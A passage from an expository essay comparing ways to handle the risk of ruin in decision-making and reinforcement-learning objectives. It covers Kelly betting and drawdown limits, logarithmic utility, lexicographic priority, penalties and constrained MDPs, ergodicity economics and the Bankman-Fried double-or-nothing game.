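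Some approximations of the Kelly stake also lead to overbetting. Hsieh and Barmish consider a bet that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. The Kelly stake is two-thirds of wealth, which gives a growth rate of 4% per bet. Two approximations from the finance literature recommend staking more than the gambler has, and capping the stake at 100% of wealth gives a growth rate of −1.7%. One of them replaces the logarithm with a quadratic curve that is accurate for small gains and losses but stays finite at zero wealth, so it lacks the infinite penalty that kept the gambler from staking everything.

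Borrowing makes this problem worse. Ziemba and MacLean simulate an investor who divides money between shares, with an average return of 10.2% and a volatility of 20.3%, and government bills that pay 3.9%. A formula that assumes continuous trading puts 153% of wealth into shares, borrowing the excess, but the simulated investor can adjust the holdings only once a year for 40 years. Each of the four strategies that borrowed ended in debt in at least one of 3,000 runs, even the one that put only 120% into shares. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) proves that expected logarithmic growth is minus infinity whenever a borrowed position has a positive chance of losing more than the wealth behind it. An investor who applied the logarithm directly to the yearly returns, instead of assuming continuous trading, would have rejected all four strategies.

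### Kelly betting with a limit on drawdown

Choosing half Kelly, or any other fraction, is a rule of thumb. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, instead maximise the growth rate under an explicit limit on drawdown, meaning a fall below the starting wealth. If the gambler starts with 1, the limit is

P(wealth ever falls below α) < β.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, for example, he accepts less than a 10% chance of ever being down more than 30%.

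In general there is no formula for this probability, and the problem is hard to solve directly. Busseti and colleagues replace the limit with a stricter condition on a single round. If R is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, they require

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, with λ = ln β / ln α.

The condition is convex, meaning any mixture of two permitted bets is also permitted, so standard software can find the best permitted bet. When a favourable bet exists, the condition always allows some betting.

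Lundberg's proof shows that this condition is sufficient, with the logarithm of wealth replacing the insurer's surplus. His quantity e^(−νR), where R is the surplus, becomes W^(−λ), where W is the gambler's wealth. The expected value of W^(−λ) never rises above 1, and W^(−λ) exceeds α^(−λ) once wealth falls below α. The probability that wealth falls below α is therefore less than α^λ, which equals β.

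Lundberg's insurer takes its business as given and solves for the coefficient, whereas the gambler chooses the coefficient first and then reduces his bets until they satisfy the inequality.

For the even-money bet with probability 0.6, full Kelly satisfies the condition exactly at λ = 1, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The bettor's chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth is therefore less than 50%. The continuous model gives exactly 50% because wealth there cannot jump past a level on the way down. To keep the chance of ever losing 30% of the starting wealth under 10%, λ has to be 6.46. The stake then drops from 20% to 5.4% of wealth, and the growth rate from 2% to 0.9%. The same λ limits the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth to about 1%.

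Busseti and colleagues tested the method on a problem with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, using 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds. With full Kelly bets, wealth grew at 6.2% per round but fell below 0.7 of its starting value in 40% of runs. With the constrained bets, it grew at 4.3% and fell below that level in 7.3% of runs. When the researchers relaxed λ until the measured risk was about 10%, growth rose to 4.7%, compared with around 3.5% for a fractional Kelly bet with the same risk. The constrained method did better because it can change the mix of bets as well as their total size. In a second problem, with an infinite range of returns, it did no better than fractional Kelly.

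*Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (Long, 2026) studies bets where only one outcome can win, as in a horse race, at odds that favour the bookmaker. Under a standard assumption about the unconstrained problem, the gambler backs the same outcomes with and without the risk constraint and changes only the amounts.

A limit on drawdown protects the gambler's starting wealth much better than it protects wealth he gains later. With a stake of 5.4%, seven losses in a row cost him 32% of his wealth, and such a run is certain to occur in an endless series of bets. By then his wealth has probably grown enough that he still has far more than he started with, but that may not help him if his commitments have grown too.

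### Ruin that leaves something behind

A logarithmic objective rules out ruin only if ruin takes the quantity inside the logarithm to zero. A climber's death leaves his savings untouched, so it does not change the logarithm of his wealth. A gambler who has lost his last dollar has zero wealth, but he is not permanently ruined if he can still earn a wage. The designer's choice of what goes inside the logarithm therefore determines how much risk of ruin the agent takes.

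In case B, let this quantity be the discounted total of the agent's rewards plus 10 units that it has already banked and keeps whatever happens. At γ = 0.99, declining gives 10 + 100 = 110. Accepting gives 130 if the agent survives and 10 if it does not. It accepts if

(1 − p) ln 130 + p ln 10 > ln 110,

which means any p below ln(130/110)/ln(130/10), or about 6.5%. The limit depends heavily on the amount in the bank.

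| Units banked and kept | Largest p accepted in case B |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 15.9% |

An agent with nothing banked refuses every risk. With a thousandth of a unit banked, worth about a hundred-thousandth of its future, it accepts up to a 1.6% chance of losing that future. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the banked amount approaches zero, but so slowly that an agent with a trillionth of a unit still accepts a risk of about 0.6%. As the banked amount grows, the largest risk the agent accepts approaches one in six, the limit for discounted reward without a penalty.

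An agent with logarithmic utility will still accept any risk of ruin short of certainty if the reward is high enough, because the logarithm has no upper limit. If the reward for accepting were 12 per step instead of 1.2, the agent with 10 units banked would take a 50% chance of ruin. The agent with a penalty of 102 would take an 84% chance, so the logarithm is more restrictive here, but neither objective sets a limit on risk that holds for every reward.

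In Case C, by contrast, the criterion cannot rank Safe and Risky if ruin counts as zero, because both have an expected logarithm of minus infinity. Shortening the horizon helped when the agent minimised the ruin probability, but it does not help here, because hazards of 0.0001 and 0.001 both give minus infinity even over a single step.

The agent again ranks Safe above Risky if it maximises the expected logarithm of its total undiscounted reward before ruin. Playing Safe multiplies its expected lifetime by ten, which adds about ln 10 to the expected logarithm, while Risky's higher reward per step adds only ln 1.2. The agent therefore plays Safe unless Risky gives a reward of at least about 10 per step, nearly the same threshold as for an agent that maximises expected total reward. But ruin is no longer infinitely bad under the logarithmic objective, and in case A the agent would play Risky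 rather than stop after fewer than a few hundred safe steps.

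## Absolute priority for avoiding ruin

An agent with a finite penalty on ruin will risk ruin if the reward is high enough, and so will an agent with logarithmic utility if ruin leaves it with anything. An agent with a lexicographic objective never makes this trade, because it compares rewards only between options with the same probability of ruin. In cases A and B it refuses every risk. An agent that only minimises the probability of ruin does the same, but it has no preference between two equally safe actions, whereas the lexicographic agent takes the one with the higher reward.

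### Outcomes without a price

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) contrasts two planning problems. In one, someone with a concert ticket can hire a business jet, which will almost certainly arrive on time, or take a cheap flight with a connection that may fail. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. In the other, climbers are planning an ascent of Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers may place infinite value on their lives. They want the route with the best chance of success, and they consider cost only when routes have the same chance.

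Many philosophers have given some considerations absolute priority. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) mentions Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, and Cardinal Newman, who thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding ruin means that no gain, however large, justifies any increase in the risk of ruin. One argument for this is that nothing can compensate an agent that no longer exists, but that shows only that the agent loses all its future rewards if it is ruined.

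Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* discusses a practical defence of absolute priority that Bartha and DesRoches published in 2021. When nobody can state the probabilities and values precisely, a rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may lead to better decisions than a calculation with invented numbers, even if other gains could in principle outweigh a catastrophe.

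### The continuity axiom and Hausner's theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expected value of a single number, its utility, if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Continuity concerns three lotteries, where p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r. It requires some probability α at which the agent is indifferent between q and a mixture of the other two:

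αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q.

In case B, let p be a wage of 1.2 forever, q a wage of 1 forever and r immediate ruin. For a discounted agent without a penalty, α is five-sixths, which matches the earlier one-in-six limit on the risk it accepts. A penalty of 102 raises α to 91%. Continuity guarantees that such an α exists, and it must be below 1 if p is strictly better than q. Any agent that satisfies the axiom will therefore accept some risk of ruin for a chance at p instead of q.

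In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without the continuity axiom, an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still maximises expected utility, but its utilities may be vectors. The agent compares these vectors by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. An agent can therefore refuse to accept any increase in the probability of ruin in exchange for other benefits and still satisfy those three axioms. Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries the vectors need.

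### Safety First

Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome. Their Safety First axiom ranks any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome below every lottery without it. This breaks continuity, because a mixture that gives p with probability α and ruin otherwise is worse than q for every α below 1 and better than q at α = 1, so no α makes the agent indifferent. They keep continuity for comparisons among safe outcomes.

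A safe outcome with ordinary utility u then scores (0, u), and the unsafe outcome scores (−1, 0). A lottery with a probability s of safety, and an expected utility of u if it turns out safe, scores

(s − 1, su).

The first entry is minus the probability of ruin. The second entry matters only when two lotteries have the same s, and in that case ranking by su is the same as ranking by u.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, suppose the rest of the run is worth (v₁, v₂) and the current step gives a reward of r. The whole run is then worth

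(v₁, (1 + v₁)r + γv₂).

The current reward is multiplied by 1 + v₁, the chance that the agent is never ruined later. A run that ends in ruin therefore scores (−1, 0), however much the agent earned before it. In case C every policy scores (−1, 0), so the objective cannot rank them. A lexicographic agent that also counts rewards earned before ruin can use those rewards to break the tie, and it then makes the same choice as a discounted agent without a penalty.

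### A multiplier of exactly 1

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, never randomises and depends only on the current state. To prove this, they find the actions that are best for the first entry, discard all others, and then solve an ordinary problem for the second entry. They assume that each entry of the future value is multiplied by a number below 1, like a discount factor.

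The ruin entry in their own construction, v₁, does not meet this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the objective that motivates it. The multiplier that carries v₁ from one step to the next is exactly 1, because ruin tomorrow must score −1 today, the same as immediate ruin.

Case A shows what can go wrong. Let x be the lowest probability of ruin that a live agent can achieve. Playing Safe leaves x unchanged, and playing Risky gives 0.001 + 0.999x, so x has to satisfy

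x = min(x, 0.001 + 0.999x).

The correct answer is 0, but every number from 0 to 1 satisfies the equation. An algorithm that starts with the pessimistic guess of 1 never revises it. At x = 1, both actions appear to make ruin certain, so the algorithm breaks the tie by reward and plays Risky. Starting from 0 avoids the error.

A multiplier of 0.99 would leave 0 as the only solution, but it would also discount late ruin. Certain ruin at step 300 would again count for less than a 10% chance of ruin at step 1, and because avoiding ruin has absolute priority, no difference in reward could reverse that ranking.

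The theorem's conclusion still holds for ruin, by a different argument. If the agent uses only actions that keep its lowest achievable ruin probability the same on average, its actual chance of ruin can't exceed that probability's starting value. If rewards are discounted, the usual theory gives the best policy among these actions.

This argument fails if safety means reaching a goal. An agent with a 90% chance of reaching its goal can wait one step and still have a 90% chance, so an agent that waits forever passes the test at every step but never reaches the goal. Kolobov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a policy which may never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost, and their algorithm checks for such loops. Under that assumption, they prove that some optimal policy for undiscounted costs depends only on the current state and never randomises.

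### Infinite penalties and dead ends

With an infinite penalty for ruin, avoiding it takes absolute priority in cases A and B, where one option is perfectly safe. The penalty fails on Everest, where every route has some chance of death and therefore an infinite expected penalty. A route with a 1% chance of death scores no better than one with a 99% chance. Logarithmic utility had the same problem in case C.

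Kolobov and colleagues call a state from which the agent cannot reach its goal a dead end. Their infinite-penalty model ranks policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, then by their expected cost over successful runs, rather than by adding up infinite costs. To calculate this expected cost, they weight each move by how often it occurs in successful runs. For example, if an action leads equally often to a camp with an 80% chance of success and to one with a 40% chance, two-thirds of the successful runs pass through the first camp.

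Their finite-penalty model charges D for a dead end. This needs some care too. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

so a state with some hope of success scores worse than a dead end, however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up at any time and pay D.

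They prove that the two models have the same optimal policies once D exceeds a finite threshold, which depends on the hazards, as it did for the penalty K. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent may choose either.

They also compared the models on 21 benchmark planning problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500, which they chose by inspecting the problems, gave a policy that was optimal under both models every time. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster. This is good evidence for using a penalty when hazards are large enough for a designer to notice, but weak evidence for using one when hazards are very rare, since case A needed a penalty of 202,000 for a one-in-a-million hazard.

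### A penalty, a limit and strict priority compared

A designer can also set a limit on the probability of ruin and maximise reward within it, as Hipp did for dividends. Such problems are called constrained Markov decision processes. Suppose the agent in case B has two offers, one modest and one bold, and can still decline both. The table shows each option's discounted value at γ = 0.99 for several penalties.

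| Option | Reward per step | Chance of ruin at the start | No penalty | K = 102 | K = 1,000 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Modest | 1.2 | 1% | 118.8 | 117.8 | 108.8 | 98.8 |
| Bold | 1.5 | 10% | 135 | 124.8 | 35 | −65 |

With a penalty of K for ruin, the agent takes the bold offer if K is below 180, the modest one if K is between 180 and 1,880, and neither if K is above 1,880. Under strict priority, it declines both, and would do so even if each gave a reward of a million per step. If it had to accept one, it would take the modest offer, however much larger the bold offer's reward was.

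If the chance of ruin is limited to 5%, the agent can accept the modest offer but cannot take the bold one with certainty. Its best policy is to take the bold offer with probability 4/9 and the modest one otherwise. This policy has a total chance of ruin of exactly 5% and is worth 126.

As in the earlier example from Massiani and colleagues, no penalty makes this policy the only optimum. At K = 180, both offers score 117, as does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that such ties arise whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise.

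A limit on ruin also violates independence. The agent ranks the modest offer above the bold one because the bold one breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the agent gets the offer or has to decline. The total risk with the bold offer is then only 5%, which is within the limit, and the gamble is worth 117.5 with the bold offer and 109.4 with the modest one. Mixing each offer with the same third option, declining, has reversed their order. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that strict priority violates only continuity, whereas a constrained problem violates independence as well.

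### Why the starting state matters

The coin toss also shows why the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. If half of all runs start with no offers, an agent that receives offers can always choose the bold one, since the overall chance of ruin is 5%. If every run starts with offers, the agent can choose the bold one only four times in nine. The agent faces the same decision in both cases, but in the first, the runs without offers leave part of the allowance for ruin to the other runs.

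Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. The agent earns a main reward and a second reward, and the expected value of the second must not fall below 0. If the agent starts on the right, it earns 1 on both. If it starts on the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right for a main reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. An agent that always starts on the left must never move. If it starts there three-quarters of the time, it should move with probability 1/3, and if it starts there at most half the time, it should always move.

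A designer might reasonably object to a machine that decides at random whether to risk disaster. Szepesvári notes that randomising makes an engineering system harder to explain and to hold to account. But in the example with the two offers, ruling out randomisation lowers the value of the best policy from 126 to 118.8. In larger problems with several limits, it is NP-hard even to find out whether any policy can satisfy the limits without randomising.

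### When tiny differences decide

The main objection to strict priority is that it lets negligible differences in risk outweigh everything else. Suppose one option has a 5% chance of ruin and yields a reward of 1 per step, while another has a chance of 5% plus one in a trillion and yields a million per step. The strict agent takes the first option. If it estimated the risks by experiment, it would need around 10²³ trials of each option just to reduce the statistical error to the size of the difference, so in practice estimation errors would determine its choice.

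Exact ties in ruin probability are rare outside simple models, so the agent would hardly ever compare rewards. It would behave much like the insurer that never pays a dividend because it minimises its ruin probability.

Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN first ran in 2008. Critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, argued that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justifiable, but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain that the critics were wrong. Under strict priority, even a tiny probability that they were right would have required cancelling the experiment, whatever its benefits.

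A defender might reply that cancelling could also raise the risk of extinction, for instance by depriving people of knowledge they later need. If so, the decision would depend on which of two minute probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either. The agent could still choose, since some option usually has the lowest estimated risk, but its estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork.

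Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people cannot trade one goal against another, and that such cases may be uncommon. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) suggests that policies that minimise the chance of failure may be too conservative, and allows any policy whose chance of failure is at most ε. The resulting optimal policy is a lottery over fixed policies, chosen separately for each starting state.

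### Tolerance bands and thresholds

A tolerance band softens the priority by treating two options as tied if their ruin probabilities differ by less than some small amount. Suppose the band is 0.1%, and three options have ruin probabilities of 0%, 0.08% and 0.16%, with rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4. The agent prefers the second option to the first and the third to the second, because each pair ties on ruin and the agent then chooses the higher reward. But it prefers the first to the third, because their ruin probabilities differ by more than the band, so its preferences form a cycle.

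Measuring the band from the safest available option removes the cycle, but then an option the agent never takes can change its choice. Given only the second and third options, the agent picks the third. If the first is also available, the third falls outside the band and the agent switches to the second.

The other common reply is to set a threshold below which the agent ignores the risk of ruin. Stefánsson objects that a precise threshold again gives tiny differences in risk enormous importance. If one more professor's dissent raised the estimated risk of the collider from just below the threshold to just above it, no benefit could then justify the experiment. A vague threshold seems more reasonable, but he argues that it leads either to cycles like the one above or to situations in which no option is permissible.

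He finds the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. If a health policy treats some number of intensive-care patients as catastrophic, one extra patient can turn a harm that money can outweigh into one that no amount of money can. Extinction may have no such borderline. In a formal model, a state is either absorbing or not, but the designer still has to decide which absorbing states count as ruin.

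Thresholds also fail when risks add up. Huemer considers a court that must never knowingly punish the innocent, but may ignore a small enough chance of doing so. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the court convicts only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. Each conviction is then permissible. But if each case is close to that limit, a series of a little over a thousand convictions is impermissible, because the chance that at least one is wrongful exceeds 5%. After 100,000 convictions, that chance is above 99%.

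Applying the threshold to the whole series solves this problem, as Hipp's allowance did for a single insurer. But someone then has to decide whose actions share the allowance. If all courts share one allowance, the standard of proof rises with each conviction anywhere. If each juror has a separate allowance, a verdict may depend on how many trials the jurors have already sat through.

Huemer also considers limiting the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. With a limit of 10%, a soldier could not choose a tactic with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. But he could launch a missile at one of ten cities picked at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because no one would face a risk above 10%.

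### Whether ruin should have a price

In many problems, giving absolute priority to avoiding ruin leads to the same choices as assigning ruin a large enough finite penalty. This is true if there are finitely many policies and rewards have a known upper limit. The two approaches differ only if risks can be arbitrarily small or rewards arbitrarily large. Someone who gives avoiding ruin absolute priority must therefore be willing to give up every other benefit to reduce its probability by one in a trillion.

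People who cross a road to run an errand don't give absolute priority to avoiding their own deaths. This is weak evidence about extinction, which would leave nobody to benefit from the gain. Stefánsson assumes that even extinction is only finitely bad, and quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argues that humanity is a finite species on a finite planet. If extinction is finitely bad and the benefits can be measured on the same scale, some risk of extinction is small enough to accept for a given benefit. A defender of strict priority would have to show that the harm of extinction and the benefits are not on the same scale.

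Huemer doubts that any evidence supports absolute priority rather than a very large finite weight. He prefers the view that if certain ruin gives the agent a reason of weight W against an action, a probability p of ruin gives it a reason of weight pW. This is the expected penalty with W in place of K. It has no threshold and no cycle, but the designer still has to choose W.

The practical argument for strict priority is easier to test. Researchers could take problems whose true probabilities are known, give each rule the same inaccurate estimates, and compare how often the agents are ruined and how much they earn. Strict priority should do well when one option is clearly safer than the rest, but when the ruin probabilities are close together, agents that use a penalty or a limit should earn far more at almost the same risk.

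## Averaging over time or over possible outcomes

Every objective so far weights possible outcomes by their probabilities. Even a lexicographic agent compares expected rewards once the chances of ruin are equal. An expectation is an average over all possible histories, but an agent lives through only one of them, and if that one ends in ruin, the others cannot help it. Some physicists conclude that such an agent should not maximise its expected wealth. Most economists agree, but argue that it should maximise the expected utility of its wealth instead.

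### A favourable game that loses money

Much of the dispute concerns one bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's stake and tails takes away 40%, so the stake grows by 5% per round on average. If a player stakes everything in every round, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is 1.05¹⁰⁰ times the starting amount, or about 130 times.

Almost every such player loses money. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Heads and tails come up about equally often over a long run, so wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, 14% of players are ahead, and after 1,000 rounds only about one in 7,000 is. The expected value is correct, but after 100 tosses about 96% of it comes from the roughly one in 300 runs with at least 64 heads.

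A player who stakes only a fraction f of current wealth has a growth rate of

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

This is highest at f = 0.25 and falls to zero at f = 0.5.

| Fraction staked | Expected growth per round | Growth rate | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 82% |
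| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.3% | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

### The case for averaging over time

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) give two reasons to care about an expectation. First, a member of a large group that shares its resources receives something close to the group's average. Second, an expectation can describe what happens to one individual over time, but only if the quantity is ergodic. A quantity is ergodic in their sense if its expected value stays constant and its average along a single history converges to that value with probability 1.

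Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic, so Peters and Gell-Mann look for a quantity that is, which depends on how the gamble repeats. If the player bets $1 every round, the gains add up and the change in wealth is ergodic, averaging 5 cents per round in almost every history. If the player bets a fraction of current wealth, the gains multiply and the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Its average converges to the growth rate, so the player should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

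In this argument the logarithm comes from how gains accumulate, not from a player's taste for risk, so a cautious player and a bold one should both stake a quarter of their wealth. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, notes that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility leads to the same equation. But Bernoulli also accepted a rival proposal, the square root of wealth, which has no interpretation as a growth rate. Peters objects that this freedom to choose a utility function lets people justify reckless behaviour. In the coin toss, a player with square-root utility stakes half their wealth, the fraction at which growth stops.

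The two theories often recommend the same action. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that a growth maximiser and an expected-utility maximiser behave identically if the utility function matches the transformation that makes changes in wealth ergodic. Their behaviour differs when the dynamics change. For example, if gains start to add instead of multiplying, the growth maximiser switches from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth to maximising expected wealth, while someone with logarithmic utility keeps maximising the expected logarithm. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out the axioms that a growth maximiser's preferences must satisfy, so that economists can see where these differ from the standard axioms.

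Peters and Gell-Mann consider most one-time gambles badly posed, because the result of a gamble affects what the player can do next. Their exception is a bet on a coin toss after which the player dies, and they say their methods were not developed for it.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, recalls offering colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single toss but was willing to take 100, since he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. He needed only 34 wins to make a profit, and the chance of that is above 99.9%.

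Samuelson proves that this combination is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the last toss, whatever had happened before it. The toss before that is then effectively the last, so they would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. The series makes a loss much less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. The theorem does not rule out the series for someone with logarithmic utility, because they refuse the single bet only when their wealth is below $200.

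He applied the same distinction to growth rates in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011). In a long game, the player with the highest growth rate will almost certainly end up richer than a rival, but their strategy may not have the higher expected utility, however long the game lasts. In the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their money each round has a 96% chance of being ahead of one who stakes half after 1,000 rounds. Yet expected square-root utility is 4.7 times as high for the player who stakes half, and the ratio keeps growing with the number of rounds. For someone with this utility function, switching from half to a quarter for 1,000 rounds is as bad as giving up 95% of their starting money.

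In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson starts by conceding that someone who maximises expected log wealth will end up richer than him with a probability that approaches one as the number of bets grows.

He also attacks the rule of choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But Z beats X unless X brings its gain and Z its loss, which has a probability of only 26%, so the rule also ranks Z above X, creating a cycle. This is a good argument against defending Kelly betting by the chance of being ahead. It doesn't apply to ranking options by growth rate, which can't produce a cycle because each option has a single growth rate.

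Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. The Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only when utility is logarithmic, and he says its supporters never claimed otherwise. His most useful argument, which comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, is that the best long-run strategy depends on which utility function stays fixed as the game gets longer. If the utility of final wealth stays fixed, Samuelson is right, and the Kelly strategy does not even approach the best one. If the utility of the growth rate achieved stays fixed, the Kelly strategy becomes optimal in the long run, because each strategy's growth rate settles at a known value.

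Under Markowitz's distinction, much of the argument depends on what the money is for. How much food and housing a pension buys depends on final wealth. It is harder to think of someone who cares about the growth rate regardless of the final sum, though a fund manager who competes on returns may come close.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, grants that Samuelson's criticism will not move anyone who rejects expected utility, and instead examines what ergodicity economics predicts. He considers an investor who divides money between shares and cash. A growth maximiser puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² into shares, where μ is their average return, r the interest rate and σ the volatility. Expected utility theory divides that fraction by the investor's degree of risk aversion, so the two theories agree when risk aversion equals 1, which corresponds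 to logarithmic utility. If shares return four percentage points more than cash with a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser holds only shares, while an investor with a risk aversion of 2 holds half in shares.

Toda then adds wages and spending over three periods of life. He writes that any competent doctoral student in economics could solve that problem, but that he has not seen how ergodicity economics would treat it. This gap is serious because an investor who only maximised growth would never spend any money.

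The label "pseudoscience" is harder to defend. Toda calls the theory unfalsifiable, but he acknowledges that data could refute the prediction in his own share example. If people who understand the odds consistently hold half the share the formula prescribes, the theory is wrong about them. The same data would not refute expected utility theory, which can be fitted to them afterwards with a risk aversion of 2.

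In another critique, Matthew Ford and John Kay (2023) argued that ergodicity economics avoids the real problem because it operates only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that uncertainty is large where their model applies, and that laboratory experiments can distinguish the model from expected utility theory. Ford and Kay wrote in their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that their criticism remained unanswered.

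The coin toss suggests why they talk past each other. After 1,000 rounds of staking a quarter, the growth rate is almost always close to 0.6% per round, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points that shrinks as the game goes on. But about two-thirds of players end with between 15 and 17,000 times what they started with, and this range widens with every round.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports the main experiment. Subjects chose among gambles that multiplied their wealth in one setting and gambles that added to it in another. Their choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility in the first setting and roughly linear utility in the second. Growth maximisation predicts this shift, but a person with one fixed utility function for wealth should not show it. Toda points out that other economists have criticised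 the experiment. Even if the result holds up, it does not address Samuelson's objection, which was about how people should choose rather than how they do.

### Double or nothing

The coin toss never takes a player to zero. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put a harsher game to Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that he wanted to maximise total welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* reproduces the exchange.

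Bankman-Fried's one reservation was that the two Earths must not interact, because if they did, the second might not double the value. Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024 referred to his willingness to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth.

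Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After 20 rounds the expected number is 1.49, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51²⁰, or about 1 in 700,000. In that case there are just over a million Earths, which is the enormously valuable existence Bankman-Fried described.

If the game has no last round, maximising expected value gives no usable answer. Planning to stop after n rounds has an expected value of 1.02ⁿ, so planning to stop after n + 1 is always better, and no stopping point is best. Never stopping is the worst plan, because the agent is ruined with probability 1 and ends up with nothing. But an agent that reasons one round ahead never stops, because at each round, playing once more and then stopping has a higher expected value than stopping now.

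Random stopping does not help. An agent that quits with a probability of 1% before each round has an infinite expected value but only a 2% chance of ending with anything left. Lowering the quitting probability to 0.5% halves that chance, but the expected value is still infinite, so expected value cannot rank the two strategies.

A growth maximiser refuses to play, whatever the odds and the prize, because the logarithm acts as an infinite penalty on ruin.

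Ordinary risk aversion also rejects the gamble, but only if the prize is small enough. A commenter on the EA Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* uses the square root of the number of Earths as the utility function. Playing for two Earths is then worth 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, against 1 for declining, and the commenter concludes that nobody needs ergodicity economics to escape the puzzle. But with a prize of four Earths, playing is worth 0.51 × √4, or 1.02, and the problem returns. The same happens with any utility function that has no upper limit, provided that ruin has a finite utility, because some prize is always large enough to double the utility of what the agent already has.

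A bounded utility function stops the game. Suppose x Earths have a utility of x/(x + K), which approaches 1 as x grows and reaches one-half at x = K. The agent then plays as long as

0.51 × 2x/(2x + K) > x/(x + K), which means x < K/49.

With K at 40, the agent never plays. With K at 100, it plays two rounds, has a 26% chance of survival, and stops at four Earths. With K at 1,000, it plays five rounds and has a 3.5% chance of survival. The upper limit guarantees that the agent stops, but if a designer sets it high, the agent will still lose the Earth in nearly every history.

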